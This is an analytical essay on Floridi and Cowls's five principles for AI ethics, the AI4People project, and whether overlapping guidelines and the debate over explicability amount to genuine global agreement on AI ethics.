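# Floridi and Cowls's five principles for AI, and whether they show real agreement on AI ethics

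## The five principles and where they came from

The five principles for AI ethics are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's power to decide), justice (fair treatment and a fair share of the benefits) and explicability (being able to find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for it). The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the researcher Josh Cowls, both then at the University of Oxford, drew them from six sets of AI principles that other bodies had recently issued. The first four come from medical ethics, and explicability is new. Because all 47 principles in the six documents seemed to fit under these five headings, many readers have taken the framework as evidence that the world broadly agrees on what ethical AI requires.

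By 2018, many organisations had written their own principles for AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) was a response to this "principle proliferation". They argued that new lists would be repetitive if they matched the existing ones and confusing if they differed, and that either way lawmakers and standards bodies would lose time working through them. The worst outcome, in their view, was a "market for principles" in which organisations shop for the ones they like best. A company could then choose the list that already suited its conduct and truthfully say that it followed a published code of ethics.

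A single framework gives companies fewer lists of principles to choose from. It does less to reduce the temptation to choose whatever suits them, because a company can also choose among the meanings of a broad word such as "justice".

### AI4People and its recommendations

The framework was developed alongside the European project AI4People. Atomium, a Brussels institute for science, media and democracy, launched the project at the European Parliament on 20 February 2018, with more than 50 delegates from companies and civil society taking part. According to Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People, Europe's first global forum on AI ethics*, the project aimed to draft ethical guidelines and leave new regulation to others. Multinational companies needed one policy across borders, and the organisers thought principles "rooted in the European context but interpretable around the world" could help them.

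Industry took part from the start. Atomium-EISMD lists Audi, Facebook, Google, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft among the founding members. Floridi chaired the scientific committee of 12, and Cowls was its rapporteur, the person who writes up a committee's work. Most committee members were academics, but three worked for IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade association DigitalEurope. In the 2019 article, Floridi also acknowledged funding from Facebook and Google.

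The 2019 article presents a comparison already made in 2018, so it doesn't add an independent finding. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (Cowls and Floridi, 2018) introduced the five principles in June 2018. The committee's report, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), followed in November. It used the same principles as the basis for policy and promised a fuller account of the method elsewhere. The 2019 article covers the same six documents, often in the same sentences.

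The AI4People Institute, a non-profit that continues the AI4People project, says that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) "fully adopted" the framework and that the EU's AI Act grew out of it. Floridi and Cowls make the weaker claim that the HLEG "largely adopted" their principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. Floridi was also a member of the HLEG, so the similarity between the framework and the guidelines is poor evidence that separate groups reached the same view.

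The committee's own contribution was a set of 20 recommendations for Europe, which it sorted by four verbs:

- *Assess* (three recommendations). Policymakers should find out whether existing institutions, such as civil courts, can put right the harm that AI systems cause. They should also establish which decisions people ought not to hand over to AI at all.
- *Develop* (eight). Most of the proposed institutions fall here. One is an EU oversight agency that would evaluate and supervise AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs, with monitoring after release. Another is a process for redress, which might include an "AI ombudsperson" to make sure that someone audits allegedly unfair uses of AI.
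- *Incentivise* (six). EU money should go to AI that is socially preferable and "not merely acceptable", to research across disciplines, and to special zones with lighter rules where developers can test their systems.
- *Support* (three). Professional codes of conduct, better-trained company boards and new school and university courses would help people inside and outside the industry to act on the principles.

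An oversight agency is a large request from a project intended to avoid new regulation. It also doesn't follow from the principles, since a person could accept all five and still prefer to leave supervision to the courts or to the existing regulators of cars, banks and medical devices.

### The model from medical ethics

Four of the principles come from principlism, an approach to medical ethics that starts from a few general principles and works out what they require in each case. Its founders, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, taught ethical theory to doctors, nurses and scientists at Georgetown University in the mid-1970s. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and Childress towards deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They found that they could still agree on a common set of principles. On the fortieth anniversary of their book,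 *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), they recalled that this discovery was probably its true beginning.

The four principles of bioethics are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* calls them "mid-level norms". They are more specific than grand theories such as utilitarianism and more general than judgements about particular cases. Two doctors can therefore both accept "avoid harm" without agreeing on why harm is bad, but they often can't decide what to do from that principle alone.

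Each principle binds only *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it, and Beauchamp and Childress refuse to rank the four in advance. For example, respect for a person's liberty can give way to quarantine when an infection threatens others. The principles are applied to decisions through specification and balancing. *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics* (Beauchamp, 2003) defines specification as making a general norm precise enough to guide action while keeping the moral commitment behind it. Balancing means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict.

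The principle "respect autonomy" becomes usable once someone specifies whose choices it protects, for instance those of competent adults about their own treatment. Beauchamp concluded that an adult Jehovah's Witness has a reasonable basis for refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If a parent refuses a transfusion for a child, the parent's wishes conflict with the duty to protect the child, and someone has to weigh the two. Beauchamp concluded that overruling the parent is morally required, not merely permitted.

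Critics doubt that the principles themselves produce such verdicts. As Braus (2024) recounts in *Compassionate Principlism*, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected early on that no moral theory unites the four principles, so they cannot yield clear and coherent rules. On this view, people rely on their own outside values to reach a decision and use the principles as a checklist. Beauchamp and Childress reply that some conflict and ambiguity is part of moral life. Raanan Gillon, a supporter, considers the lack of a fixed order of priority a major advantage. This dispute also applies when people carry the four principles over from medicine to AI.

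Floridi and Cowls explain their choice of this model in a single sentence, writing that of all the branches of applied ethics, bioethics is most like digital ethics "in dealing ecologically with new forms of agents, patients, and environments". In this philosophical sense, an agent is whatever acts and a patient is whatever is acted on. They cite Floridi's earlier book on the ethics of information in support. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt later disputed the likeness between medicine and AI. The parallel is most plausible where an AI system, like a medical treatment, affects people who did not make it and cannot easily judge it.

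### The four principles restated for AI

Floridi and Cowls define AI by its results, without assuming that the machine thinks. A dishwasher, they point out, cleans plates as well as a person does and needs no intelligence to do it. They treat AI as "a reservoir of smart agency on tap", a supply of action that people can draw on. Most of their ethical questions are therefore about who uses AI and whom it affects.

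Beneficence is the easiest of the four bioethics principles to find in the source documents. The Montreal Declaration, which came out of a forum at the University of Montreal, says AI should promote "the well-being of all sentient creatures", while the engineers' association IEEE refers only to "human well-being". A House of Lords committee and the Asilomar AI Principles, a list from a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, use the phrase "common good". The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, extends the aim to "a good environment for future generations". Floridi and Cowls group all of these under well-being, dignity and sustaining the planet. This heading covers both the Montreal and IEEE versions, although only the Montreal version would require a developer to consider animals.

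Non-maleficence is distinct from beneficence, because a hospital that never adopts a useful diagnostic system does no harm with it but no good either. Floridi and colleagues count the underuse of AI, whether from fear or clumsy regulation, as a problem in its own right. They place privacy, security and what they call "capability caution" under non-maleficence. Privacy is a principle in five of the six documents. The Asilomar AI Principles also warn of an AI arms race and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities, and urge caution over "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups, asked that AI operate "within secure constraints".

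These warnings leave open whether the duty to avoid harm falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology itself. Floridi and Cowls compare this to asking whether to guard against Frankenstein or his monster. The choice matters in practice because a duty on developers calls for professional rules and liability, while a duty on the machine calls for limits in its design. In 2018 Floridi and colleagues answered that nobody needs to choose, since the point is to prevent harm whether it comes from human intent or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. The 2019 article omits that answer and leaves the question to the principle of autonomy.

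In medicine, autonomy is a patient's right to decide about treatment, and patients usually lose it against their will, when illness leaves them unable to decide. With AI, people willingly give up some of their power to decide because the machine is quicker or better at the task. The principle therefore has to balance the decisions people keep against those they hand over. The EGE defended people's freedom "to set their own standards and norms". The Lords committee asked more narrowly that nobody give AI the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The Asilomar drafters came closest to Floridi and Cowls's own view by demanding that humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".

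Floridi and Cowls call their version of autonomy "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. People choose which decisions to make themselves, and may delegate the rest where an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control. They must be able to take back any decision they delegate. For example, an airline pilot can switch on the autopilot, but can also switch it off and fly the plane.

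The pilot who delegates control can also take it back, but the people affected by a delegated decision often have no such power. When a bank lets software judge loan applications, the bank has chosen to delegate and can reverse that choice, while the applicant had no say in it and can't reverse it. Floridi and Cowls recognise that the power to decide is unequally distributed across society, and they leave the consequences to the principle of justice.

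Justice in medicine mostly concerns the distribution of resources, such as places in a trial of a new treatment. Floridi and colleagues found three senses of the word in the AI documents: correcting past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms to existing social structures. The Montreal Declaration seeks to "eliminate all types of discrimination", and the Asilomar Principles refer to "shared prosperity". Only the EGE defended solidarity, meaning systems of mutual assistance such as social insurance and public healthcare. Floridi and colleagues suspected that this reflected the EGE's European origin.

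The principles overlap. Both the Partnership and the Asilomar drafters wanted AI to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", but Floridi and colleagues discuss the phrase under beneficence when it comes from the Partnership and under justice when it comes from Asilomar. The identical wording also suggests that one group borrowed from the other, or that both used a common source.

### Doctor or patient

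The committee noticed that the documents also differ in how they place people in relation to AI. The EGE said that AI itself should contribute to global justice, while the Montreal drafters said that the *development* of AI should promote it, which gives the task to the developers. The Lords committee hoped only that people would flourish "alongside" AI. Floridi and his co-authors asked, in medical terms, whether "we" are the patient who receives the treatment, the doctor who prescribes it, or both.

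Floridi and Cowls ask whether we are AI's doctors or its patients, and answer that it depends on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity designs the technology, and almost everyone else lives with the results. The same person can be in both positions, as when an engineer who builds credit-scoring software applies for a mortgage. People affected by AI need to know what it does and whom to hold responsible if it goes wrong, and Floridi and Cowls thought the four medical principles did not cover this.

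Floridi and Cowls therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility and accountability. Intelligibility means that people can find out how an AI system works, and accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation is responsible for how it works. In the framework, explicability makes it possible to apply the other four principles.

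## How far the guidelines overlap

Floridi and Cowls base their claim that these five principles are enough on a comparison of six documents. To be included, a document had to be no more than three years old and deal with AI's effect on society as a whole, which ruled out guidance for a single industry. Its publisher had to be an authoritative "multi-stakeholder" organisation of at least national scope, one in which different interests such as companies and civil society groups take part.

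Floridi and Cowls applied the last condition loosely. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the EGE as a group of academics who specialise in the ethics of science and technology. The House of Lords committee consists of members of Parliament. Neither brings companies and campaigners together as the Partnership on AI does. They also did not describe searching for other documents that met the conditions, so the six are best understood as prominent examples.

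### The 47 principles

| Document | Principles counted |
|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (January 2017) | 18 of 23 |
| Montreal Declaration, first version (November 2017) | 7 |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version (December 2017) | 5 |
| EGE statement on AI and robotics (March 2018) | 9 |
| House of Lords committee, *AI in the UK* (April 2018) | 5 |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI (as they stood in 2018) | 3 of 8 |
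| Total | 47 |

Floridi and Cowls give only the total of 47 and the exclusions, but a reader can work out how many principles came from each document. Asilomar has 18, the Partnership three and the Lords committee five. The EGE proposed nine, according to the draft guidelines the AI HLEG published in December 2018. That leaves 12, which matches the IEEE's five general principles (human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and the avoidance of misuse) plus the seven in the first Montreal text. The HLEG got the total wrong. It said AI4People had surveyed the EGE's nine principles and 36 others, which makes 45.

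Floridi and Cowls write that their five principles capture "every one of the 47" principles they compared, a total that leaves out ten of the original 57. They excluded five that the Asilomar drafters had headed "research issues", which they said concern the practicalities of developing AI in universities and companies, and five of the Partnership's tenets, which they treated as aims for the organisation itself. Both exclusions make sense in a comparison about society at large, but they also removed some of the principles least likely to fit the five. For example, a rule about how research teams should work together isn't obviously a matter of justice or beneficence.

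### Reading the table

Floridi and Cowls marked which of the five principles they had found in each document:

| | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | • | • | • | • | • |
| Asilomar | • | • | • | • | • |
| EGE | • | • | • | • | • |
| IEEE | • | • | | | • |
| Montreal | • | • | • | • | • |
| Partnership | • | • | | • | • |

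The table has 27 of 30 possible marks. Its gaps match the text, where Floridi and Cowls find autonomy stated explicitly in only four documents. They still conclude that each principle appears in "almost every" document, which overstates how common autonomy is, since a third of the sample lacks it.

Several marks depend on judgement, and a more lenient reader could have filled all 30 cells, while a stricter one could have left several more empty. For justice, Floridi and colleagues cited the Lords committee's hope that citizens would "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI, which could just as well be beneficence. They also cited the Partnership's promise to "respect the interests of all parties" affected by AI, which could belong under non-maleficence. The IEEE has no mark for justice or autonomy, although one of its principles is human rights, which ordinarily include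 equal treatment and personal freedom.

Every document has a mark in the explicability column, partly because covering either intelligibility or accountability was enough to earn one. Of the terms that Floridi and Cowls quote, only the IEEE's cover both. The Lords committee called for "intelligibility", the Partnership for systems that are "understandable and interpretable", and the Asilomar drafters for "transparency". The term quoted from the EGE changed from "accountability" in 2018 to "transparency" in 2019, but the conclusion stayed the same. Floridi and Cowls quote no term from Montreal. These documents may well address the missing half elsewhere, but the published evidence doesn't establish that they do.

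The 2019 article does not list which of the five principles each of the 47 was assigned to, and it does not report that a second person sorted them independently. Researchers often use a second coder to check whether two people following the same rules get the same result. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the overlap comes from the documents and how much from the sorting.

### What a failure to fit would have looked like

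Headings as broad as "do good" and "avoid harm" can cover almost any recommendation, because people recommend what they think is good and warn against what they think is harmful. The HLEG's draft, which used the same five headings, put both "wealth maximization" and environmental protection under beneficence, though these aims would soon conflict if a government pursued wealth regardless of the consequences. Dignity can also fit under several headings. Floridi and Cowls placed it under beneficence, whereas the HLEG derived autonomy from it and also listed it among the things that AI must not harm.

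The comparison could still have failed to show agreement. One of the groups might have left out most of the five principles, or rejected one outright, for instance by proposing that people give machines authority they can never take back. Floridi and Cowls report no such rejection. Their comparison supports the modest finding that in 2017 and 2018, six prominent groups shared a broad list of concerns and none openly opposed an item on it.

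The four principles of medical ethics failed to cover everything in the documents, so Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, explicability. This was a sensible way to build a framework, but it means they used the same documents to develop the headings and to show that the headings fit. A stricter test would apply the five headings, without changing them, to documents that were not used to develop them.

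### The later documents

The published table has three further rows, for AI4People, the HLEG's guidelines and the recommendation on AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Each has all five marks, which raises the total to 42 out of 45. None of the three is independent confirmation, however, because AI4People used the framework, and the HLEG, which included Floridi, presented the five principles in its draft as "proposed and justified" by AI4People. Floridi and Cowls write that the HLEG's guidelines then influenced the OECD's recommendation, which reached 42 countries.

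The HLEG also had a direct link to the original sample, which included the EGE's statement. Smuha, who coordinated the group, reports that an EGE representative presented the statement at the first meeting, in June 2018, and that the members later built on it. They saw agreement with earlier lists as an advantage, and wrote in their draft of "the benefits of convergence". The later rows are good evidence that the framework had influence.

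The HLEG's row is also wrong about the final guidelines. The April 2019 version omits beneficence and has only four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The error is probably because Floridi and Cowls cite the final version together with the draft, which had all five. According to Smuha, the inclusion of beneficence was among the most controversial points in the group, and members often did not divide according to the interests they represented. The final guidelines do include "societal and environmental wellbeing" among seven more concrete requirements, so a reader could still find beneficence in them, but the group left it out of the principles after debating it.

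### A larger sample

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents to find out whether a global agreement on AI ethics was emerging. Private companies had issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, and universities, professional societies, international bodies and others the rest. The researchers grouped related terms from the documents, or "codes", into 11 principles. The last column below shows where each principle would go in Floridi and Cowls's framework.

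| Principle in Jobin and colleagues | Documents out of 84 | Heading in Floridi and Cowls |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explicability |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Justice |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Non-maleficence |
| Responsibility | 60 | Explicability |
| Privacy | 47 | Non-maleficence |
| Beneficence | 41 | Beneficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | No clear place |
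| Sustainability | 14 | Beneficence |
| Dignity | 13 | Beneficence |
| Solidarity | 6 | Justice |

Ten of the 11 principles fit into the framework, which supports its claim to cover the field. The exception is trust, which is arguably a result that people hope for when they follow the other principles. Some drafters also warned against having too much of it.

The frequencies are less favourable, since no principle appears in all 84 documents. Beneficence and autonomy each appear in fewer than half, although Floridi and Cowls found beneficence in all six of their documents and thought it the easiest principle to observe. The difference comes partly from the choice of documents. Floridi and Cowls wanted statements about AI and society as a whole, which tend to mention every major value. The larger collection includes papers on narrower subjects such as radiology, chatbots and data protection.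 These papers may have omitted well-being because it was outside their subject, so a missing principle isn't evidence of disagreement.

Jobin and colleagues also reported convergence on five principles, but theirs were transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, the five that appear in more than half of the documents. The number depends on how the researchers grouped the principles. If they had followed Floridi and Cowls in placing privacy under non-maleficence and combining responsibility with transparency as explicability, then explicability, justice and non-maleficence would certainly have appeared in more than half. Beneficence, with dignity and sustainability placed under it, would also have done so if at least two documents mentioned either one without already counting under beneficence. Autonomy would have stayed below half.

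Smaller coding decisions matter too. Floridi and Cowls treat reversibility, the ability to take a decision back from a machine, as part of autonomy, while Jobin and colleagues put it under justice. Jobin and colleagues also count "empowerment" as a sign of autonomy, so under their coding the Partnership's wish to "benefit and empower as many people as possible" would fill one of the three gaps in Floridi and Cowls's table. The Social Science Research Council's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* describes another comparison, of 36 documents, by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The researchers found growing consensus on eight themes, and they too kept privacy and accountability as separate themes.

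This larger study isn't fully independent of the smaller one. Effy Vayena co-wrote the larger study and also belonged to the AI4People committee. The 84 documents include all six that Floridi and Cowls used, as well as the AI4People report and the HLEG's final guidelines. Removing these eight documents would make little difference to the main counts. Even if all eight call for transparency, so do 65 of the other 76, or 86%. Autonomy would still appear in fewer than half of those 76, however many of the eight include it. It is harder to correct for organisations that appear more than once. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has three reports in the collection, and Microsoft, IBM, Intel and the IEEE have two documents each. The counts therefore measure how many documents contain a principle rather than how many separate groups hold it.

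Jobin and colleagues warned against treating the totals as agreement, because they found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant and required.

### Beyond the West

Floridi and Cowls acknowledged that all six of their documents came either from initiatives with a global scope or from Western liberal democracies. They wrote that the framework would benefit from the views of regions and cultures missing from the sample, particularly China. The AI4People committee had likewise described its report as "a European approach" meant to complement others. But Floridi and Cowls rejected the idea that ethics is a European speciality, and argued that once people from more places have helped to broaden such a framework, companies and governments everywhere have a duty to follow it.

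The collection of 84 documents only partly closed the gap. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third. Japan had four, while India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each. China had none, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues concluded that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others, and that this put local knowledge and cultural pluralism at risk.

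Governments have since published many more documents. In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin reported in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* on a search covering 205 states and territories. They identified 95 countries with a national AI strategy and analysed 74 strategies, including those of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. They recorded the goals, methods and principles in each strategy, counting each version of an updated strategy separately.

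"Ethical AI use" appears as a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies (92%). Privacy, transparency and trust are consistent themes within it, and mentions of explainability and reliability increased after 2020. The overlap therefore extends well beyond the Western organisations that Floridi and Cowls studied, at least for the themes closest to explicability and privacy.

The agreement is weaker on more specific commitments. Respect for human dignity appears in fewer than 35 strategies, and so does diversity and inclusion. Only 23 strategies include human rights as a goal, whereas 59 include becoming a leader in AI. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt the same general language but differ on the commitments needed to put it into practice. Their headline figure of 68 has the same weakness as the five principles, because "ethical AI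 use" is a broad code that covers ten narrower ones. A strategy that emphasises privacy and another that emphasises dignity can both count towards it.

The low figure for human rights refers to rights as a goal, and Faveri and Bhasin have a separate code for rights as a principle. A national AI strategy is mainly an economic plan, and a government may protect rights through its constitution and ordinary laws. The figure is therefore better evidence of what governments want from AI than of which values they reject. The study also excluded 11 strategies because they were not in English, so it may have missed ideas that are uncommon in English-language policy.

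Borrowing may again explain the similarities. Faveri and Bhasin compared regional and national AI strategies in three regions and found the closest match in the African Union. They suggest that many member states had limited capacity to develop an AI policy alone and drew heavily on the regional document. In the European Union, governments followed the Commission closely on economic goals and regulation, but most gave less weight to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did.

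## Whether explicability is a principle of its own

Floridi and Cowls call explicability "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw". They argue that all six documents call for people to be able to understand how AI reaches decisions and to hold someone to account for them, and that the four older principles depend on this. People can't tell whether AI is doing good or harm unless they understand what it does. They can't sensibly choose what to delegate to AI without "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us". And victims of a serious mistake can't get justice unless they know whom to hold accountable, which requires some understanding of why the mistake happened.

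People can sometimes tell whether an AI tool does good or harm without knowing how it works. A hospital, for example, can discover that a tool is harmful by comparing the survival of patients treated with and without it. Understanding the tool matters more when doctors want to find a fault before it hurts anyone, or to repair it afterwards.

A system can also satisfy one half of explicability without the other. Suppose a bank's software rejects every loan applicant who earns less than 3,000 euros a month. The system is intelligible because anyone can understand the rule. But if the bank and the software company blame each other, a rejected applicant has nobody to complain to, so the system is not accountable. The reverse is true when a hospital accepts full legal responsibility for a diagnostic system that none of its doctors can explain.

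### The pneumonia model

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited an older machine-learning model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Such predictions could help a hospital decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which contradicts ordinary medical knowledge.

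The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had gone into intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of the typical patient. But the hospital would need the prediction before deciding on treatment. If it had relied on the model, it would have sent people with asthma home and denied them the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

Intelligibility would require that developers and doctors can find the link between asthma and low risk and learn where it came from. The model's calculations could reveal only the link, because it came from how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. Accountability would require a particular person or organisation to answer for the choice to use the model, including any failure to check it and any harm to patients. Neither requirement is enough alone, because a developer might notice the asthma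 rule and leave it in place if correcting it was nobody's job, and a hospital might compensate the families and still miss the next fault.

The asthma rule was also unusually easy to catch, since any doctor would recognise it as wrong. The original developers were more worried that the model might contain other faults nobody would notice.

### Four principles, five or seven

Most critics of the fifth principle agree that doctors should want to understand the AI systems they use, but doubt that this calls for a new principle. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) examined seven white papers on AI from associations of radiologists and radiographers. All seven gave the opacity of AI systems as a reason for wanting to understand them, but none cited a framework of five principles.

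The three researchers then derived the duty to explain from principles that doctors already accept. Doctors must avoid harm, so they need to be able to spot a system's errors. They must respect autonomy, so they owe patients the information needed for informed consent. Under justice, a patient who is refused care can demand a reason. If the four principles already require all this, a fifth adds no new duty, and a longer list dilutes each principle and makes conflicts between them harder to follow. Ursin and co-authors still saw some value in the word "explicability", because it reminds doctors that communicating with patients takes more effort than disclosing information.

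Floridi and Cowls treat privacy as part of non-maleficence, not as a separate principle. By the same reasoning, they could have divided explicability among the older principles.

The derivation works best in medicine, where informed consent already obliges doctors to explain themselves, but banks have no comparable tradition with their borrowers. Other critics argue more generally that a principle is a basic standard that supports other moral standards. Explicability seems instead to depend on other standards, because people want it in order to avoid harm, treat others fairly or choose freely. These critics call it an epistemic requirement, meaning something people need to know in order to follow a principle, rather than a final end.

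For example, an opaque program might control traffic lights, shorten journeys and treat nobody unfairly. It is hard to say what would be morally wrong with its opacity. But the critics admit that someone may have to understand the program to be sure that it doesn't, for instance, slow down traffic in poorer districts.

In earlier work with Matteo Turilli, Floridi took a similar view, describing transparency as a "pro-ethical condition", which can help or hinder ethical principles but is not one itself. Floridi and Cowls come close to saying the same about explicability when they call it the principle that enables the others.

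Michele Loi, Christoph Heitz and Markus Christen have the opposite complaint. In a 2020 comparison of 20 ethics codes, they proposed adding control, transparency and accountability to the four principles of bioethics. The bank and hospital examples support separating at least transparency from accountability, since either can be missing without the other and they need different remedies. Whether a list has four, five or seven principles depends largely on how finely it divides the same demands.

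### A reply from medical ethics

A defender of the fifth principle can answer that the critics expect too much of a principle. The original four were mid-level norms, and explicability can be one too. People with different moral theories can agree that it is reckless for a doctor to rely on a tool that the doctor knows no one can understand.

On this view, a principle can serve other principles. In 2005 the philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle" for bioethics, under which people should make the basic moral values strengthen one another. Like explicability, it is a principle about the other four.

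This reply succeeds against the claim that every principle must be a final end, but it is less successful against the charge of redundancy. DeMarco held that nobody could derive mutuality from the four principles, whereas Ursin and co-authors derived explicability from them. Many rules are also acceptable to every moral theory without counting as principles. For example, surgeons should be sober and use clean instruments, but bioethics treats these rules as ways to avoid harm, not as separate principles. The better argument for a separate heading is practical, because the problem arises across many uses of AI and developers can easily neglect it without a reminder.

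Another objection concerns a double standard. Doctors often decide by intuition and can't always report their real reasons. If explicability is a principle of medical ethics, then either much ordinary medicine violates it or machines have to meet a higher standard than people. Defenders answer that doctors absorb the norms of their training and profession, so others can explain a doctor's decisions by studying those norms, even when the doctor can't put the reasons into words. They argue that an AI system has no such background of norms that it has learned and colleagues have tested.

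The pneumonia model weakens that contrast, because its mistake also had a social explanation in the hospitals' practice of sending patients with asthma to intensive care. And professional norms explain doctors' usual behaviour better than a particular doctor's decision to send a patient home. The contrast is clearer for accountability, because a medical board can question doctors and take away their licences, while a model can't be penalised.

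### Which decisions need an explanation

Beyond the dispute over explicability's status, Robbins (2019) argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the principle has the wrong target, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and nobody concludes that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, a rejected loan application needs an explanation whether a person or a machine rejected it, but a move in the board game Go does not.

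A requirement that all AI be explicable would therefore rule out some useful systems. Robbins gives the example of software that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it couldn't cause harm, since a patient whose cardiac arrest it missed would be no worse off than without it. But operators might come to assume that nothing is wrong whenever the software raises no alert, as Robbins acknowledges in a footnote.

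Floridi and colleagues had limited their policy recommendation to systems that make "socially significant decisions", although they stated the principle itself without that limit. Robbins answers such qualifications by arguing that once someone has specified which decisions need explaining, the rule no longer has anything to do with AI. Robbins is right about the duty, which applies equally to a human loan officer, but overlooks that a bank can ask the officer for reasons and may have no way to get them from an opaque model. The same duty therefore requires new work when the bank replaces the officer with the model.

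Robbins also describes a "catch-22". An explanation is useful only to someone who can judge whether the system relied on acceptable considerations. If a lender learns that a model counted an applicant's height, the lender knows to reject the result. But a lender who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that no decision requiring an explanation should be left to machine learning.

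The pneumonia case shows a gap in this argument. A doctor who cannot list every relevant factor and give each its proper weight can still see that asthma should not lower a patient's estimated risk, because rejecting one bad reason takes much less knowledge than replacing the whole model.

Robbins's later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), questions the explanations themselves. Some widely used methods take a finished model and estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result. Robbins compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read, since people can't check it against the original. Such an explanation might still suggest something worth testing, such as an unknown sign of skin cancer, but Robbins sees no ethical value in it. Doctors can check a diagnosis of skin cancer with a biopsy, with or without an explanation. No equivalent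 test can show that a hiring system has picked the best candidate, and Robbins argues that in such cases people should be debating which considerations to use in the first place.

The comparison with translation overstates the difficulty of answering some simple questions. Someone who suspects that a model handles asthma incorrectly can change that one entry in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk changes. This would be enough to expose the fault, though it wouldn't explain the whole model.

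In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) takes a more moderate position, treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, like the four principles of bioethics. Cheon limits this duty to morally significant uses such as sentencing, job interviews and predictive policing. Accuracy may outweigh it in a medical diagnosis, and speed may outweigh it in an emergency. A full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal private information about an applicant. This position avoids most of Robbins's objection about low-risk systems.

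### Explained to whom, and for what

Robbins and Cheon disagree about who should receive the explanation. In the 2019 paper, Robbins argued that it should go to the person using the system, so that they can accept or overrule the result. Applicants who learn that a lender rejected them for having too much debt relative to their income usually can't tell whether the figure justified the rejection, but a loan officer can. Cheon thinks the people affected should receive explanations too, because explanations give them good grounds for trust as well as supporting the autonomy of those who make the decisions.

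Floridi and Cowls want AI to be explicable to patients and customers as well as designers and engineers, but they don't say whose needs come first if one explanation can't serve everyone. A heat map of a brain scan may help a radiologist check a diagnosis but mean nothing to the patient. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) found they had to distinguish four levels of explicability for informed consent alone.

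Floridi and colleagues recommended procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, they suggested that technical proofs could establish that a system is trustworthy without revealing its confidential details. A judge might then be able to hold someone accountable even if the person affected learned almost nothing about how the system worked.

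These differences weaken the case for consensus. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe academics, governments and civil society groups as moving towards agreement that AI must be explainable. They object that current methods often fail to meet the conditions that would make explainability a moral requirement, let alone a legal one. Even people who accept the requirement can mean different things by it. In the seven radiology papers, "transparency" and similar terms sometimes meant disclosing competing interests, sometimes getting patients' consent to use their data, and sometimes dealing with the algorithm's opacity.

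The broader guidelines differ in the same way. The Asilomar drafters wanted people to be able to find out why an AI system had caused harm, and a "competent human authority" to be able to audit explanations of judicial decisions. The Public Voice, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, claimed a right for all individuals to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them. A survey like that of Jobin and colleagues would count both as calls for transparency. Yet a lender could satisfy the Asilomar drafters by letting an auditor investigate its wrongful rejections, and still violate the right the Public Voice claimed by telling the applicants nothing.

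## Whether shared principles amount to agreement

Overlap among guidelines is only one part of the case that the world agrees on what ethical AI requires. The whole argument needs four claims:

- The guidelines contain largely the same principles.
- Groups that use the same word for a principle are committing themselves to the same thing.
- The people who write guidelines speak for the people whom AI affects.
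- Agreement on principles is enough to guide what developers and governments do.

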